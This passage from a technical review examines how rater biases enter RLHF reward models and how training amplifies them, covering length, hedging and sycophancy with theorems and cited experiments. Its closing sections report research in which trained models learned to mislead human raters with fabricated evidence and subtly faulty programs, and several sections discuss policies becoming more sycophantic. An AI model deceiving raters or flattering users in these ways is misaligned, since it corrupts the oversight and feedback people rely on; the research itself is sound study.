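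Shapira and colleagues prove that this reversal can happen no matter how often agreeing answers win. If they win often, though, the reversal requires extreme losses in the other cases. For example, if agreeing answers had a 90% chance of winning in 95% of cases, their log-odds of winning in the remaining 5% would have to fall below about −42, which no real group of raters would produce. The paper's warning therefore applies mainly to mild biases, like most of those measured in human labels.

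Raters' choices may not fit the Bradley-Terry model. Shapira and colleagues construct an example in which answers a and b agree with the user's mistake and answers c and d correct it. Raters usually prefer d to c and c to b, but they choose b over d 98% of the time. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, so the fitted model can only approximate the raters' choices. B is 0.32, mostly because raters choose b over d so often, yet the fitted model scores the agreeing answers 0.07 lower on average than the correcting ones.

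Theorem 5 limits how far such compromises can go. Let ε be the average error in the fitted probabilities on mixed pairs, and suppose that the true and fitted probabilities all lie between δ and 1 − δ. Then

$$\text{average score gap}\ \ge\ B(x)-\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}$$

If all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the fit is off by two percentage points on average, the last term is 0.22, so a B of 0.4 guarantees a gap of at least 0.18 in favour of agreement. The guarantee weakens quickly when some comparisons are nearly unanimous, because a small error in a probability near 0 or 1 means a large error in log-odds.

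Shapira and colleagues tested three public reward models on prompts containing false beliefs. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The two groups were generated with different instructions, so they may also have differed in tone and length. The test doesn't establish that raters' labels caused the higher scores, since a reward model that can't identify the right answer could make the same mistake.

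B measures bias only because the researchers already knew that the user was wrong. If it compared long and short answers, it would also reflect any real advantage of length, as win rates do.

### What choices alone cannot separate

In the numerical example, raters chose the shorter answer A 42.6% of the time. At least three accounts of their judgement predict exactly that share:

| Quality of A relative to B | Raters' tilt per 100 extra words | Log-odds of choosing A |
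|---|---|---|
| 0.5 better | 0.4 towards length | −0.3 |
| 0.3 worse | None | −0.3 |
| 1.1 worse | 0.4 against length | −0.3 |

Comparing more pairs does not reveal raters' average bias towards length if the real value of length is unknown. Ferrara and colleagues prove this for a model that gives every rater a separate bias towards some attribute of the answers. If an analyst adds a constant to the reward of every answer with the attribute and subtracts it from every rater's bias, the predicted choices stay the same. If raters' assignments overlap enough, the labels determine how much more biased one rater is than another, but they never determine the group's average bias. For example, suppose length has no real value and two raters have biases of 0.2 and 0.6 per 100 words. They would produce the same labels as two raters with biases of −0.2 and 0.2 if each extra 100 words made an answer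 better by 0.4. Ferrara and colleagues conclude that setting the average is a normative decision.

The same ambiguity arises in inferring goals from any kind of behaviour. In the 2015 essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Paul Christiano imagines a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, along with unlimited computing power. Working out what the person wants would still require a model of their mistakes. Christiano thinks simple error models are good enough in narrow domains, such as driving, but probably not for designing a city or running a company.

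Making a machine-learning model's predictions more accurate, the usual way to improve it, doesn't supply the missing error model. Christiano observes that a perfectly accurate model of human behaviour only allows imitation of people, including their mistakes. A reward model that corrects for the raters' bias can therefore be less accurate on new labels from the same raters. In the numerical example, a model that ranks B higher matches 57.4% of labels, while one that correctly ranks A higher matches 42.6%.

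Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that what a person wants cannot be inferred from their behaviour alone. They model a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains all of the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. For example, raters who pick long answers might like them and choose well, or dislike them and choose as badly as possible.

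The second explanation seems absurd, but choosing the simplest explanation that fits does not reliably rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann show why, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Some of the simplest explanations are useless, such as that everything people do is exactly what they want, or that they want nothing and just behave as they do. And reversing both the wants and the planner in a sensible explanation gives an almost equally simple one in which the person wants the opposite.

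These results depend on a "reasonable" choice of programming language, and the claim that sensible explanations are more complex than useless ones is an informal conjecture. People also infer each other's mistakes every day and often reach similar conclusions. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people share "normative assumptions" about what others want and what counts as rational, which they did not get from observing behaviour alone. Some of these assumptions are hard to dispute, such as that a rater who chose an answer with the wrong drug dose wanted the right one. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out correcting a shared bias, but any correction needs such an assumption or a standard from outside the raters' choices.

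Watching raters for longer would not necessarily help. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a user who repeatedly chooses between options and learns from the results. If the user misperceives successes and failures at fixed rates, their choices follow exactly the same pattern as those of an unbiased user whose options have different success rates from the biased user's. An observer who sees only the choices cannot do better than guessing which user made them.

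The observer may learn more by deliberately making a favoured option fail. An unbiased user will stop choosing it, while one with strong confirmation bias will discount the failures and keep choosing it. Biechy and colleagues prove that this method can identify a bias that depends on the user's beliefs, but it can fail to identify a fixed misperception, which is closer to a constant bonus for length.

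### When raters judge by different standards

So far, all raters have used the same standard. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) analyses what happens when judgements depend on hidden context. Hidden context is information that affects a rater's choice but that the reward model does not receive, such as the rater's income, mood or reading of the instructions.

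"Distributional Preference Learning: Understanding and Accounting for Hidden Context in RLHF" proves that if developers compare all pairs of answers equally often, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks answers by their Borda count, a score named after a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that people prefer it to another answer. It reflects how often people prefer an answer, but not how much the choice matters to them. In one of the paper's examples, a chatbot advises students on university admissions, and most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US government grant for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose one unit of benefit from seeing the information and 20% gain ten. Including it brings an average gain of 1.2 units, but 80% of users prefer the answer without it, so the reward model learns to score the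 answer with it lower.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that any method that learns only from comparisons affected by hidden context (factors that influence raters' choices but that the model doesn't see) will in some cases rank answers differently from their average benefit, even with unlimited comparisons. Hidden context is harmless if its effects vary independently from answer to answer, with the same distribution and an average of zero. The fitted reward model then ranks answers by their average value to raters. This result doesn't rule out harm from shared rater bias, because the average value to raters already includes anything they all overrate.

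Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset is a real example of hidden context, since raters judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part and on both together, then tested them on prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness labels preferred the harmful answer on 52.4% of these prompts, compared with 3.7% for the model trained on harmlessness labels and 25.1% for the combined model.

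Researchers have also trained models that estimate a range of scores for each answer rather than a single score. In one version, the answer's text accounted for 53% of the variation in scores when the two kinds of labels were combined, compared with 89% and 77% when they were separate. A developer could use such a drop to detect that raters were applying different standards. But if all raters overrate long answers equally, their bias adds no extra variation to detect.

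Estimating a range also makes the scale of the scores ambiguous. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that multiplying every average score and every spread by the same positive number leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. The paper fixes the scale by collecting judgements of single answers against two fixed thresholds, but if the same raters supply these judgements, they may overrate long answers there too.

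### Where the argument fails

The convergence argument does not apply to errors that cannot be predicted from the prompt or the answer. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider raters whose judgement changes under stress. Independent shifts around a stable preference would average out like other noise, but if stress is common and pushes choices in one direction, its effect can survive aggregation even when raters work independently. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose this as a hypothesis to test and have not measured such a shift.

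An isolated misconception, such as the one about Australia's capital, is an intermediate case. A flexible reward model would learn it, but the error should not affect its scores on unrelated questions.

Opposite biases in different raters can also cancel, but opposite biases on different prompts cancel less reliably. Suppose raters overrate long answers to technical questions and underrate long answers to casual ones. Length may appear to have no effect on average across the dataset, but a reward model that takes the prompt as input can learn both biases and apply each to the matching kind of question. The biases disappear only if the model can't distinguish the two kinds.

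Finally, a reward model may be unable to represent the bias. This is unlikely for length, which is easy to detect, but a preference for agreement is harder to learn because the model has to infer what the user believes. Limited ability can also make a bias worse. For example, suppose a model can measure length but not quality, and is trained on answers whose quality rises by an average of 0.2 for every 100 extra words. If raters add a bonus of 0.4 per 100 words, the model will credit length with roughly 0.6, because length is the only sign of quality it can use. The extra 0.2 comes from the correlation between length and quality rather than from rater bias, so the model would reward padding even if the raters were unbiased.

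## What happens to the bias as labels and models grow?

A reward model can overvalue length because its raters overrate long answers, and also because it measures quality poorly and uses length as a proxy. In the example at the end of the previous section, the raters' bias contributed 0.4 for every 100 extra words, and the model's poor measure of quality contributed another 0.2. That 0.2 is excess reliance, the weight a reward model gives a feature beyond the weight its raters give it.

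Larger datasets and larger models should reduce excess reliance. Suppose the model in the example learns to read quality with reliability λ, where 0 means that its reading is worthless and 1 that it is perfect. If scores are linear, the model will credit every 100 words of padding with

$$0.4 + 0.2\,(1-\lambda)$$

The credit is 0.5 at a reliability of one half and 0.4 with a perfect reading. Reducing it below 0.4 would make the model worse at predicting what raters choose.

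Researchers do not observe these weights separately in real data. They usually measure how strongly the raters' choices correlate with a feature, then do the same for the model's choices. The raters' correlation reflects both their bias and any real link between the feature and quality.

### Reward models that lean further than people

Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the same public collection of about 80,000 comparisons, on their rewritten pairs, in which one answer exaggerates a feature such as length or jargon. Having more of the exaggerated feature correlated at −0.12 with human preference but at +0.36 with a strong reward model's preference. The models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

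The five features behaved very differently. Reward models seem to share people's preference for structured answers. In a sample of 2,500 training comparisons, raters chose the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one of the two was structured. In the rewritten pairs, people and reward models both strongly favoured lists and disagreed only about 15% of the time.

Jargon is a clearer case of excess reliance. When only one answer contained jargon, raters in the training sample chose it 54.4% of the time, close to an even split. Yet the reward models contradicted the human majority on more than half of the jargon pairs and more than half of the vagueness pairs. On pairs that tested agreement with the user, the models chose the more agreeable version about as often as people did, but still differed from them in about 40% of cases. A reward model can therefore favor agreement as often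 as people do, but on different pairs.

Some of this conflict is noise, because only three people judged each pair. If 70% of the population preferred one answer, a majority of three would pick the other 22% of the time, and even a perfect model would then appear wrong. But this noise cannot push the conflict above one half, so it does not explain the results for jargon and vagueness. The exaggerated answers may also have been unlike anything in the training data, in which case the models were extrapolating from a milder pattern.

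### Fifteen million forum votes

The strongest evidence that more data helps comes from a much larger experiment. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs of replies from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. The preferred reply in each pair was the one with more upvotes minus downvotes, counting the questioner's acceptance as one extra upvote. The models trained on each pair only once.

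At intervals during training, the team used unseen pairs of replies to measure how strongly the models' predicted preferences correlated with greater length and with more headings, lists and bold text. Both correlations tended to fall as the training data grew, and they were lower in larger models, but they stayed above those in the forum votes. Length correlated more strongly than formatting with both the voters' choices and the models' predictions.

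The team also divided the unseen pairs by whether voters had preferred the longer or the shorter reply. Very early in training, a model was right on 82% of the pairs where the longer reply had won, but on only 57% of those where the shorter one had. As training data grew, accuracy on the first group stayed about the same, while each doubling of the data raised accuracy on the second group by roughly the same amount.

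Suppose voters chose the longer reply 55% of the time. The early model would have chosen it in 0.55 × 0.82 + 0.45 × 0.43 = 64% of pairs. It would choose the longer reply as often as voters did if its accuracy on pairs won by the shorter reply rose to 78%. The model can get there by learning what makes a short reply good, while still recognising good long ones.

The same training made models of every size steadily better at spotting factual errors planted in answers, and at spotting answers that were well written but irrelevant or incomplete. On questions with checkable answers in subjects such as mathematics and programming, the largest model improved on every test, while the smallest improved on none. Wang and colleagues suggest that some known weaknesses of reward models may come from too little training data.

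### What the votes left in place

Part of the remaining gap between the models' correlation with length and the voters' comes from comparing firm predictions with noisy votes, though Wang and colleagues read the gap as over-reliance on style. If 60% of voters prefer the longer reply in every pair, single votes correlate with length at only 0.2. A model that has learned the 60% exactly will predict the longer reply every time, so its predictions will correlate with length at 1. The fall in the correlation is good evidence that excess reliance shrank, but the remaining gap does not measure how much was left.

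More votes from the same forum would preserve the voters' own bias and cannot show how large it is. The team points out that longer replies may take more effort to write and therefore be better. The team measured only length and formatting, so the experiment does not show whether reliance on confident wording or agreement also fell.

Adding more forum votes did not help the models predict other people's preferences. The team tested them on votes from Chatbot Arena, ratings by trained annotators and labels produced by GPT-4. Errors on all three soon stopped falling, and on some they rose, probably because the models were giving less weight to length while some of the test labels still favored long answers. When the team adjusted for length and formatting, the 72-billion-parameter model generally did better than the 7-billion-parameter one, but more training data still did not help, and the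 team could not explain why.

Whether more data helped even depended on the judge. The team used its reward models to pick the best of 256 answers, then had language models grade the picks on two public tests. The reward models picked shorter answers as their training data grew. On one test, where the judge is instructed to value concise answers, scores kept rising until about 10 million training pairs. On the other, where the judge is instructed only to choose the best answer from a human perspective, the largest model's score peaked at 0.6 million pairs.

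The vote margin seemed to matter little, since reward models trained on pairs separated by only one or two votes did about as well as those trained on pairs separated by eleven or more. This fits the earlier calculation that new comparisons usually help more than extra judgements of old ones, although a wide margin on a forum may also mean only that many people saw the question.

### More labels or better labels

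A second large project changed how comparisons were labelled as well as how many there were. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million public comparisons and kept 26 million after checking. Annotators verified a small part of them under a strict protocol that required searching the web to check factual claims and running the code in programming answers. Language models then labelled more comparisons, using similar human-verified ones as a guide, and reward models helped filter the rest.

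The resulting reward models are much less affected by style than earlier ones. RM-Bench, a public benchmark, measures how often a reward model prefers a right answer to a wrong one under three conditions: the right answer is more detailed and heavily formatted, the wrong answer is, or the two match in style. A model that judged only substance would be equally accurate in all three.

| Reward model | Style favours the right answer | Same style | Style favours the wrong answer |
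|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 88.9% | 71.9% | 42.1% |
| Earlier Skywork, 8 billion | 70.5% | 74.2% | 49.3% |
| Skywork V2 on Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% |
| Skywork V2 on Qwen3, 8 billion | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |
| Skywork V2 on Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |

The two Qwen3 models were trained on the same comparisons, so the difference between them shows the effect of model size. The gap between the easiest and hardest conditions is 36 points in the small model and 22 in the large one. *One Bias After Another* compared the same two models on agreement with users, using only questions that each model answered correctly when nobody suggested an answer. When the user proposed a wrong answer, the small model agreed with the user 43% of the time and the large one 24%. Size therefore reduces reliance on agreement as well as on style.

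The better results on style come at least as much from better labels as from more labels. In an experiment with an early version of the dataset, Liu and colleagues added 12 million unchecked comparisons and got a reward model no better than the one trained on their small starting set. Adding checked comparisons improved the model at every stage, and about 290,000 of them were enough to beat the best earlier open model, which was almost nine times as large.

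The team also varied the information and tools annotators had. The starting model had an average benchmark score of 71.0. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised it by 0.4 points, too little to distinguish from chance differences between the sets of comparisons. Telling annotators what kind of task it was and what a good answer needed raised it by 1.1. The full protocol, with search engines and other tools, raised it by 3.2. Tools help because they give raters information that their first impressions lack.

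Reversing rejected labels also helped. The team took comparisons that had failed its checks, swapped the winner and the loser, and added them to the training data of its best model, which raised the average score from 85.8 to 88.6. Reversing the labels would have achieved nothing if they had been pure noise, wrong only half the time. They must have been wrong more often than right by the benchmarks' standard, though this does not show which features misled whoever made them.

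### The biases that remain in strong reward models

*One Bias After Another* tested five reward models, three of them from the Skywork V2 series, and found biases in every one. The length test used correct solutions to school mathematics problems, with the solutions averaging 171 words, and padded versions averaging 477. An older model favoured the padded versions. Several newer models were more likely to rank a correct solution below a wrong one when the correct solution was long. The paper links this reversal to training data that developers had selected to remove the preference for length. This suggests that carefully selecting data to remove a bias can reverse it instead.

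Hedging was a more consistent problem. All five models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure". When the correct answer began with this phrase, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. The result resembles the human preference for assertive answers, but the test did not establish that it came from raters' labels. A model could also have learned that hedging usually accompanies mistakes.

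The five models sided with a user's wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time. Two of them are built on the same 8-billion-parameter version of Llama but were trained on different preference data, and their rates were 31% and 58%. That difference cannot be due to size and probably comes from the training data, though the developers may also have trained the models differently in other ways.

### When the labels come from the standard itself

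If the target itself supplies the labels, they carry no rater bias, so more of them ought to help. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) tested this case using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as a stand-in for the truth, both to label every comparison and to grade the results. They trained smaller reward models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on between 600 and 300,000 of these labels. They then used each smaller model to choose the best of up to 8,192 answers to new prompts, and recorded the highest true score it achieved.

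The true score kept rising with the number of comparisons, M, and closely followed a straight line when plotted against √(log M). The paper's theory explains this shape. It proves that the average gain in true score cannot exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where σ is the spread of true scores among answers, K is the allowed Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting model, and p is the chance that any one answer is relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of m normally distributed scores lies about √(2 log m) standard deviations above the average. Finding a still better answer requires looking through many times more of them.

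This kind of growth is very slow. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons takes 500 times as many labels, and if the trend continued, matching the gain over that range a second time would take about 1.2 billion comparisons.

Random errors did not stop the improvement. In a second version, the team drew each label at random from the Bradley-Terry probabilities, so that 33.6% of the labels differed from the large model's actual ranking. The curve kept its shape, though it fit the data slightly less closely. So a third of the labels can be wrong without putting a ceiling on improvement, provided the errors are independent and more likely on close comparisons.

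Suppose raters share a bias toward length, so they judge answers by quality plus a bonus for length. The bonus varies as much between answers as quality does and is unrelated to it. The theorem then applies to the raters' combined score. If scores are normally distributed, half of any gain in that score comes from quality and half from length. The selected answers still get better as labels accumulate, but the gain in quality is always about 71% of what equally informative unbiased labels would give. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human labels to future work.

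### Why averaging reward models does not help

Developers can also train several reward models on the same labels and average their scores. This group of models, called an ensemble, keeps any error that its members share, just as a panel of raters does.

In 2022, Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving reported negative results with ensembles, and suspected the cause was that all the members had started from the same pretrained language model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preference labels to test ensembles with more varied members. At each of three model sizes, they pretrained five copies of a language model, changing only the random seed, and then trained each copy into a reward model five times on the same comparisons. Reward models of the same size were almost equally accurate on new comparisons, but two from different copies disagreed more than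 half the time on which of 16 answers was best.

Averaging helps with such disagreements. In a test on summarising forum posts, summaries chosen by a single reward model beat the starting model's summaries 85.3% of the time. Averaging five reward models from one copy raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five from different copies raised it to 90%.

The team then trained policies against the ensembles and found errors that averaging had not removed. About half of an assistant's answers became lists, although only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training labels were lists. Since raters showed no visible preference for lists, the reward models seem to have shared an error that did not come from the raters. Summaries doubled in length, though in this case the labels did lean slightly towards longer ones. The team also tried lowering an answer's score when the reward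 models disagreed about it, but this can't catch a mistake they all make.

Testing with a judge trained on the same labels can hide the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues graded their policies with a larger reward model trained on the same labels and with a language model that had not learned from them. The language model's grades showed more cases where further training had made answers worse.

In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) analyze what happens as an ensemble of reward models grows. Let Rₙ be the average of the reward models from n independent training runs, and r̄ the average over all the runs that the procedure could produce. For each of these two rewards, consider the policy that is ideal under the same penalty β for moving away from the starting policy. As n grows, the true reward earned by the policy for Rₙ approaches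 that earned by the policy for r̄, and the expected gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. A large ensemble therefore does about as well as training on the true reward if r̄ equals that reward, but if r̄ contains a bias, it does about as well as the policy that is ideal for the biased reward.

The proof first shows that the true rewards of two policies differ by at most a constant times the typical difference between the reward functions they optimise. The difference between Rₙ and r̄ shrinks as 1/√n because Rₙ is an average of independent draws. In the worst case, the constant grows exponentially as β falls, so an ensemble may have to be far larger to give the same guarantee under high optimisation pressure. The theorem assumes that rewards are bounded and that policies reach the ideal solution exactly. The paper does not test ensembles experimentally.

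Suppose each training run produces a reward model that adds a slightly different amount for length, with an average of 0.5 per 100 words. Of this, 0.4 comes from the raters and 0.1 from an excess reliance on length common to all runs. Averaging 500 reward models instead of five makes the estimate ten times more precise, but it is still centred on 0.5. A larger model or more comparisons could bring that average down towards 0.4.

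## How does training against the reward model enlarge the bias?

If raters prefer answers that agree with the user 60% of the time, a policy trained on their judgements can agree far more often than that. This can happen even if the bias in the reward model does not grow.

Suppose the starting model agrees with a user's false belief in 20% of its answers and corrects it in the rest. Raters choose an agreeing answer over a correcting one at odds of 1.5 to 1, so a reward model that has learned their preference perfectly scores agreeing answers about 0.4 higher. Ideal training, with a penalty of strength β for drifting from the starting model, weights each answer's original probability by *e* to the power r/β, where r is the answer's score. If scores are equally spread out within the two groups, this multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5 to the power 1/β.

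| Penalty β | Training multiplies the odds of agreement by | Share of answers that agree |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 1 | 20% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 36% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 | 65% |
| 0.1 | 58 | 94% |

Training shifts the log-odds by as much as the raters' preference when the KL penalty weight β is 1, and by ten times as much when β is 0.1. More labels would only make the estimate of that preference, 1.5, more precise.

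### The covariance results

Shapira and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let g be any feature of an answer, for instance 1 if the answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. Their first theorem states that ideal training with a drift penalty changes the average of g by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{start}}[g]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{start}}\big(g,\;e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{start}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}$$

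The right-hand side is calculated over the starting model's answers. A feature becomes more common if it correlates positively with the weight e^{r/β} among those answers, whether or not anyone intended to reward it.

The second theorem covers weak optimisation pressure, where β is large and the change is approximately Cov(g, r)/β. For a feature that an answer either has or lacks, this covariance equals p(1 − p) times the gap in average score between answers with the feature and answers without it, where p is the share of starting answers that have it. In the example, where β is 1, the approximation gives a rise of 6.5 percentage points, and the exact figure is 7.3.

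The factor p(1 − p) is small when the starting model nearly always gives the same kind of answer. With β at 0.2, the tilt that raises agreement from 20% to 65% would raise it from 1% to only 7%. A starting model that is already confident of the facts is therefore partly protected from the bias.

Best-of-n selection follows a similar rule. Let U(y) be the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than y. Answer y wins if the other n − 1 draws all score lower, which happens with probability U(y)^{n−1}, and any of the n draws could be the winner. The third theorem follows:

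$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{best of }n}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{start}}[g]=n\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{start}}\big(g,\;U^{\,n-1}\big)$$

Best-of-n selection thus depends only on how the reward model ranks the answers. Doubling every score would not change which answer is selected, but in training it would have the same effect as halving β.

Strong selection for high scores can make answers agree with the user more often, even when light selection makes them agree less. Suppose half the starting answers agree with the user and half correct the user's mistake. Correcting answers all score 0.5. Of the agreeing answers, 95% score 0, and the other 5% are charming and score 3. Agreeing answers have a lower average score, and the highest-scoring of four answers agrees only 15% of the time. A developer who tested only light selection would therefore conclude that the reward model discourages sycophancy. But a charming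 answer is more likely to turn up in a larger sample, so the best of 16 agrees 33% of the time and the best of 64 agrees 80% of the time.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive the same identity as the first theorem and use it to predict the results of training. They score a sample of the starting model's answers and compute the covariance. In their tests, fewer than a thousand answers per prompt usually gave a stable estimate of the gain in reward, though a weak drift penalty required more. A developer could estimate the change in length or agreement the same way and counter it with a penalty on that feature.

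### When quality still improves

Amplifying a bias does not always make answers worse. Suppose the reward model's score is

$$r = q + 0.5\,\ell$$

where quality q and length ℓ are independent and normally distributed among the starting model's answers, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score then has a variance of 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 and a standard deviation of 1.118. The highest of 16 draws lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the selected answer scores about 1.97. Quality accounts for 1/1.25 of each extra point of score, and every unit of quality gained brings half a unit of length. The selected answer is therefore 1.58 standard deviations better than average and 0.79 longer.

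An unbiased reward model would have raised quality by 1.77 and left length unchanged. The bias reduces the quality gain by 11%, to about what an unbiased model would achieve with 11 answers instead of 16. With 256 answers, the biased model raises quality by about 2.5 and length by 1.3. Training with a drift penalty produces the same two-to-one ratio, raising quality by 1/β and length by 0.5/β.

The outcome can be worse if longer answers tend to be poorer. If the score is q + bℓ and length correlates with quality at c, best-of-n selection changes quality by

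$$M_n\,\frac{1+bc}{\sqrt{1+b^2+2bc}}$$

where M_n is the average height of the best of n draws, 1.77 for 16. With b at 1.5 and c at −0.8, the best of 16 is 0.38 standard deviations *worse* than an average answer and 1.34 longer. Quality falls only if bc is below −1. Since no correlation is lower than −1, this requires b to exceed 1, meaning that the reward model gives length more weight than quality.

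Normal distributions make this picture too reassuring, because they let the relation between length and quality continue unchanged however long the answers become. Suppose the score is still q + 0.5ℓ, with q and ℓ independent, but readers find extreme lengths tiresome, so an answer's true value is q − ℓ². Training then changes the average true value by

$$\frac{1}{\beta}-\frac{0.25}{\beta^2}$$

The gain peaks at a penalty of β = 0.5. It has disappeared at β = 0.25, and below that the policy is worse than the starting model, even though the reward model's scores keep rising. Monteiro Paes and colleagues find a similar sensitivity for reward models in general. The value lost by training on a faulty reward depends on the exponential of the scoring error divided by β, so lowering the penalty makes each error cause a much larger loss.

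### Testing the prediction

Shapira and colleagues tested whether the tilt in a reward model's scores predicts the effect of selection. In the comparison of 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers described earlier, the tilt favoured agreement on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The prompts were factual questions with added pressure from the user. In some, the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer. In others, the user challenged the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure, and the tilt favoured agreement slightly more often on these.

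They then split the prompts by the sign of the tilt and applied best-of-n selection to answers from an instruction-tuned model. As n grew, the selected answers agreed with the user more often on prompts with a positive tilt and less often on prompts with a negative one.

This is partly true by construction, since the same reward model measured the tilt and picked the answers. But the tilt was measured on answers that a different model had written under instructions to agree or to correct, and it still predicted the direction of change among ordinary answers. Optimisation also reduced sycophancy on most of these prompts, although the model was more sycophantic overall after reinforcement learning than before it.

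### A reward for length alone

The first detailed study of amplification concerned length. By 2023, researchers knew that RLHF made answers longer, but they mostly attributed this to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then the usual learning algorithm. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied the effect with 7-billion-parameter models and three preference datasets: human judgements of long answers to open questions (WebGPT), upvotes from a technical forum (Stack), and comparisons generated by a language model (RLCD).

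To separate the effect of length from other improvements, the team grouped answers into bands of 20 tokens (word pieces) and measured how much scores rose within each band. They also trained policies without a reward model, rewarding answers only for being close to a target length somewhat above the starting average. Language models then judged answers from both kinds of policy against the starting model's answers.

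| Dataset | Average tokens before and after PPO | Share of score gain not due to length | Win rate after normal PPO | Win rate with length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

A reward based only on length thus matched the measured gains of normal training. The judges may have favored longer answers, but that does not fully explain the result. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% of the time, even though these answers averaged 141 tokens, compared with 118 for the length-trained policy. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the drift penalty discouraged repetition, so the policy had to become more descriptive to reach its target length.

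The labels in all three datasets favoured longer answers only slightly. Yet the WebGPT reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.72, and training against it more than doubled the length of answers. Some of this growth probably came from the reward model's excess reliance on length. Tripling the penalty for drifting from the starting model cut the average length from 230 tokens to 120, but that policy won only 45% of comparisons with the normally trained one. Every change to the training procedure that produced a usable policy still left answers longer than the starting model's.

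### When training makes raters less accurate

Training a policy can also change how accurately people judge its output. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. For each question, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. The researchers knew the correct answers.

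| Task and source of the training reward | Raters' error rate before and after | Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model made for this task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model from Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Raters approved the trained models' outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the outputs were barely more correct. After training, the models' arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and included more convincing made-up evidence, and their faulty programs often passed every test that the students wrote. The raters had not become careless, since readers used their full three minutes both before and after training, and students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. When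 the team rewarded correctness itself, the models became more accurate and their mistakes misled people far less often.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found that this set-up's training code had cut most of each passage from the model's input, leaving too little to determine the right answer in about 86% to 88% of examples. The reward models did not see the passage at all. When they reran the Chatbot Arena version with a newer model and full passages, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. Accuracy stayed near chance when they used the newer model with the original cuts. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the version that produced the 58.5% error rate.

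Wen and colleagues replied to the critique in its LessWrong version, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?* They argue that people short of time cannot check long articles either, and that many companies also have to shorten their inputs. The first point is a fair defence of a reward model with limited information, but it does not justify hiding the passage from the model that has to answer.

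The covariance result explains both experiments. A reward model without access to the passage can score only how an argument sounds, so training puts little pressure on the policy to give correct answers. When the reward model has the passage, its score can covary with correctness, and training then makes answers more correct. The increase from 42.9% to 58.5% is therefore good evidence that people become worse judges when a policy has learned to persuade them, but it is a poor estimate of how often ordinary RLHF teaches a policy to do so.

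### From the trained policy to the next labels

Developers often collect new labels on answers from their latest policy, so a policy that misleads raters can affect the next reward model. After training, the raters' error rate was 58.5%, which is worse than guessing between two options. If every question were equally hard and raters erred independently, a majority of 101 raters would be right 93% of the time before training and 4% after it. If raters had the same 58.5% error rate when comparing a right answer with a wrong one, a new reward model would score the right answer about 0.34 lower than the wrong one. At the original error rate, it would have scored the right answer 0.29 higher. Wen and colleagues did not train a second reward model on the later judgements, so this loop is an inference from their results.

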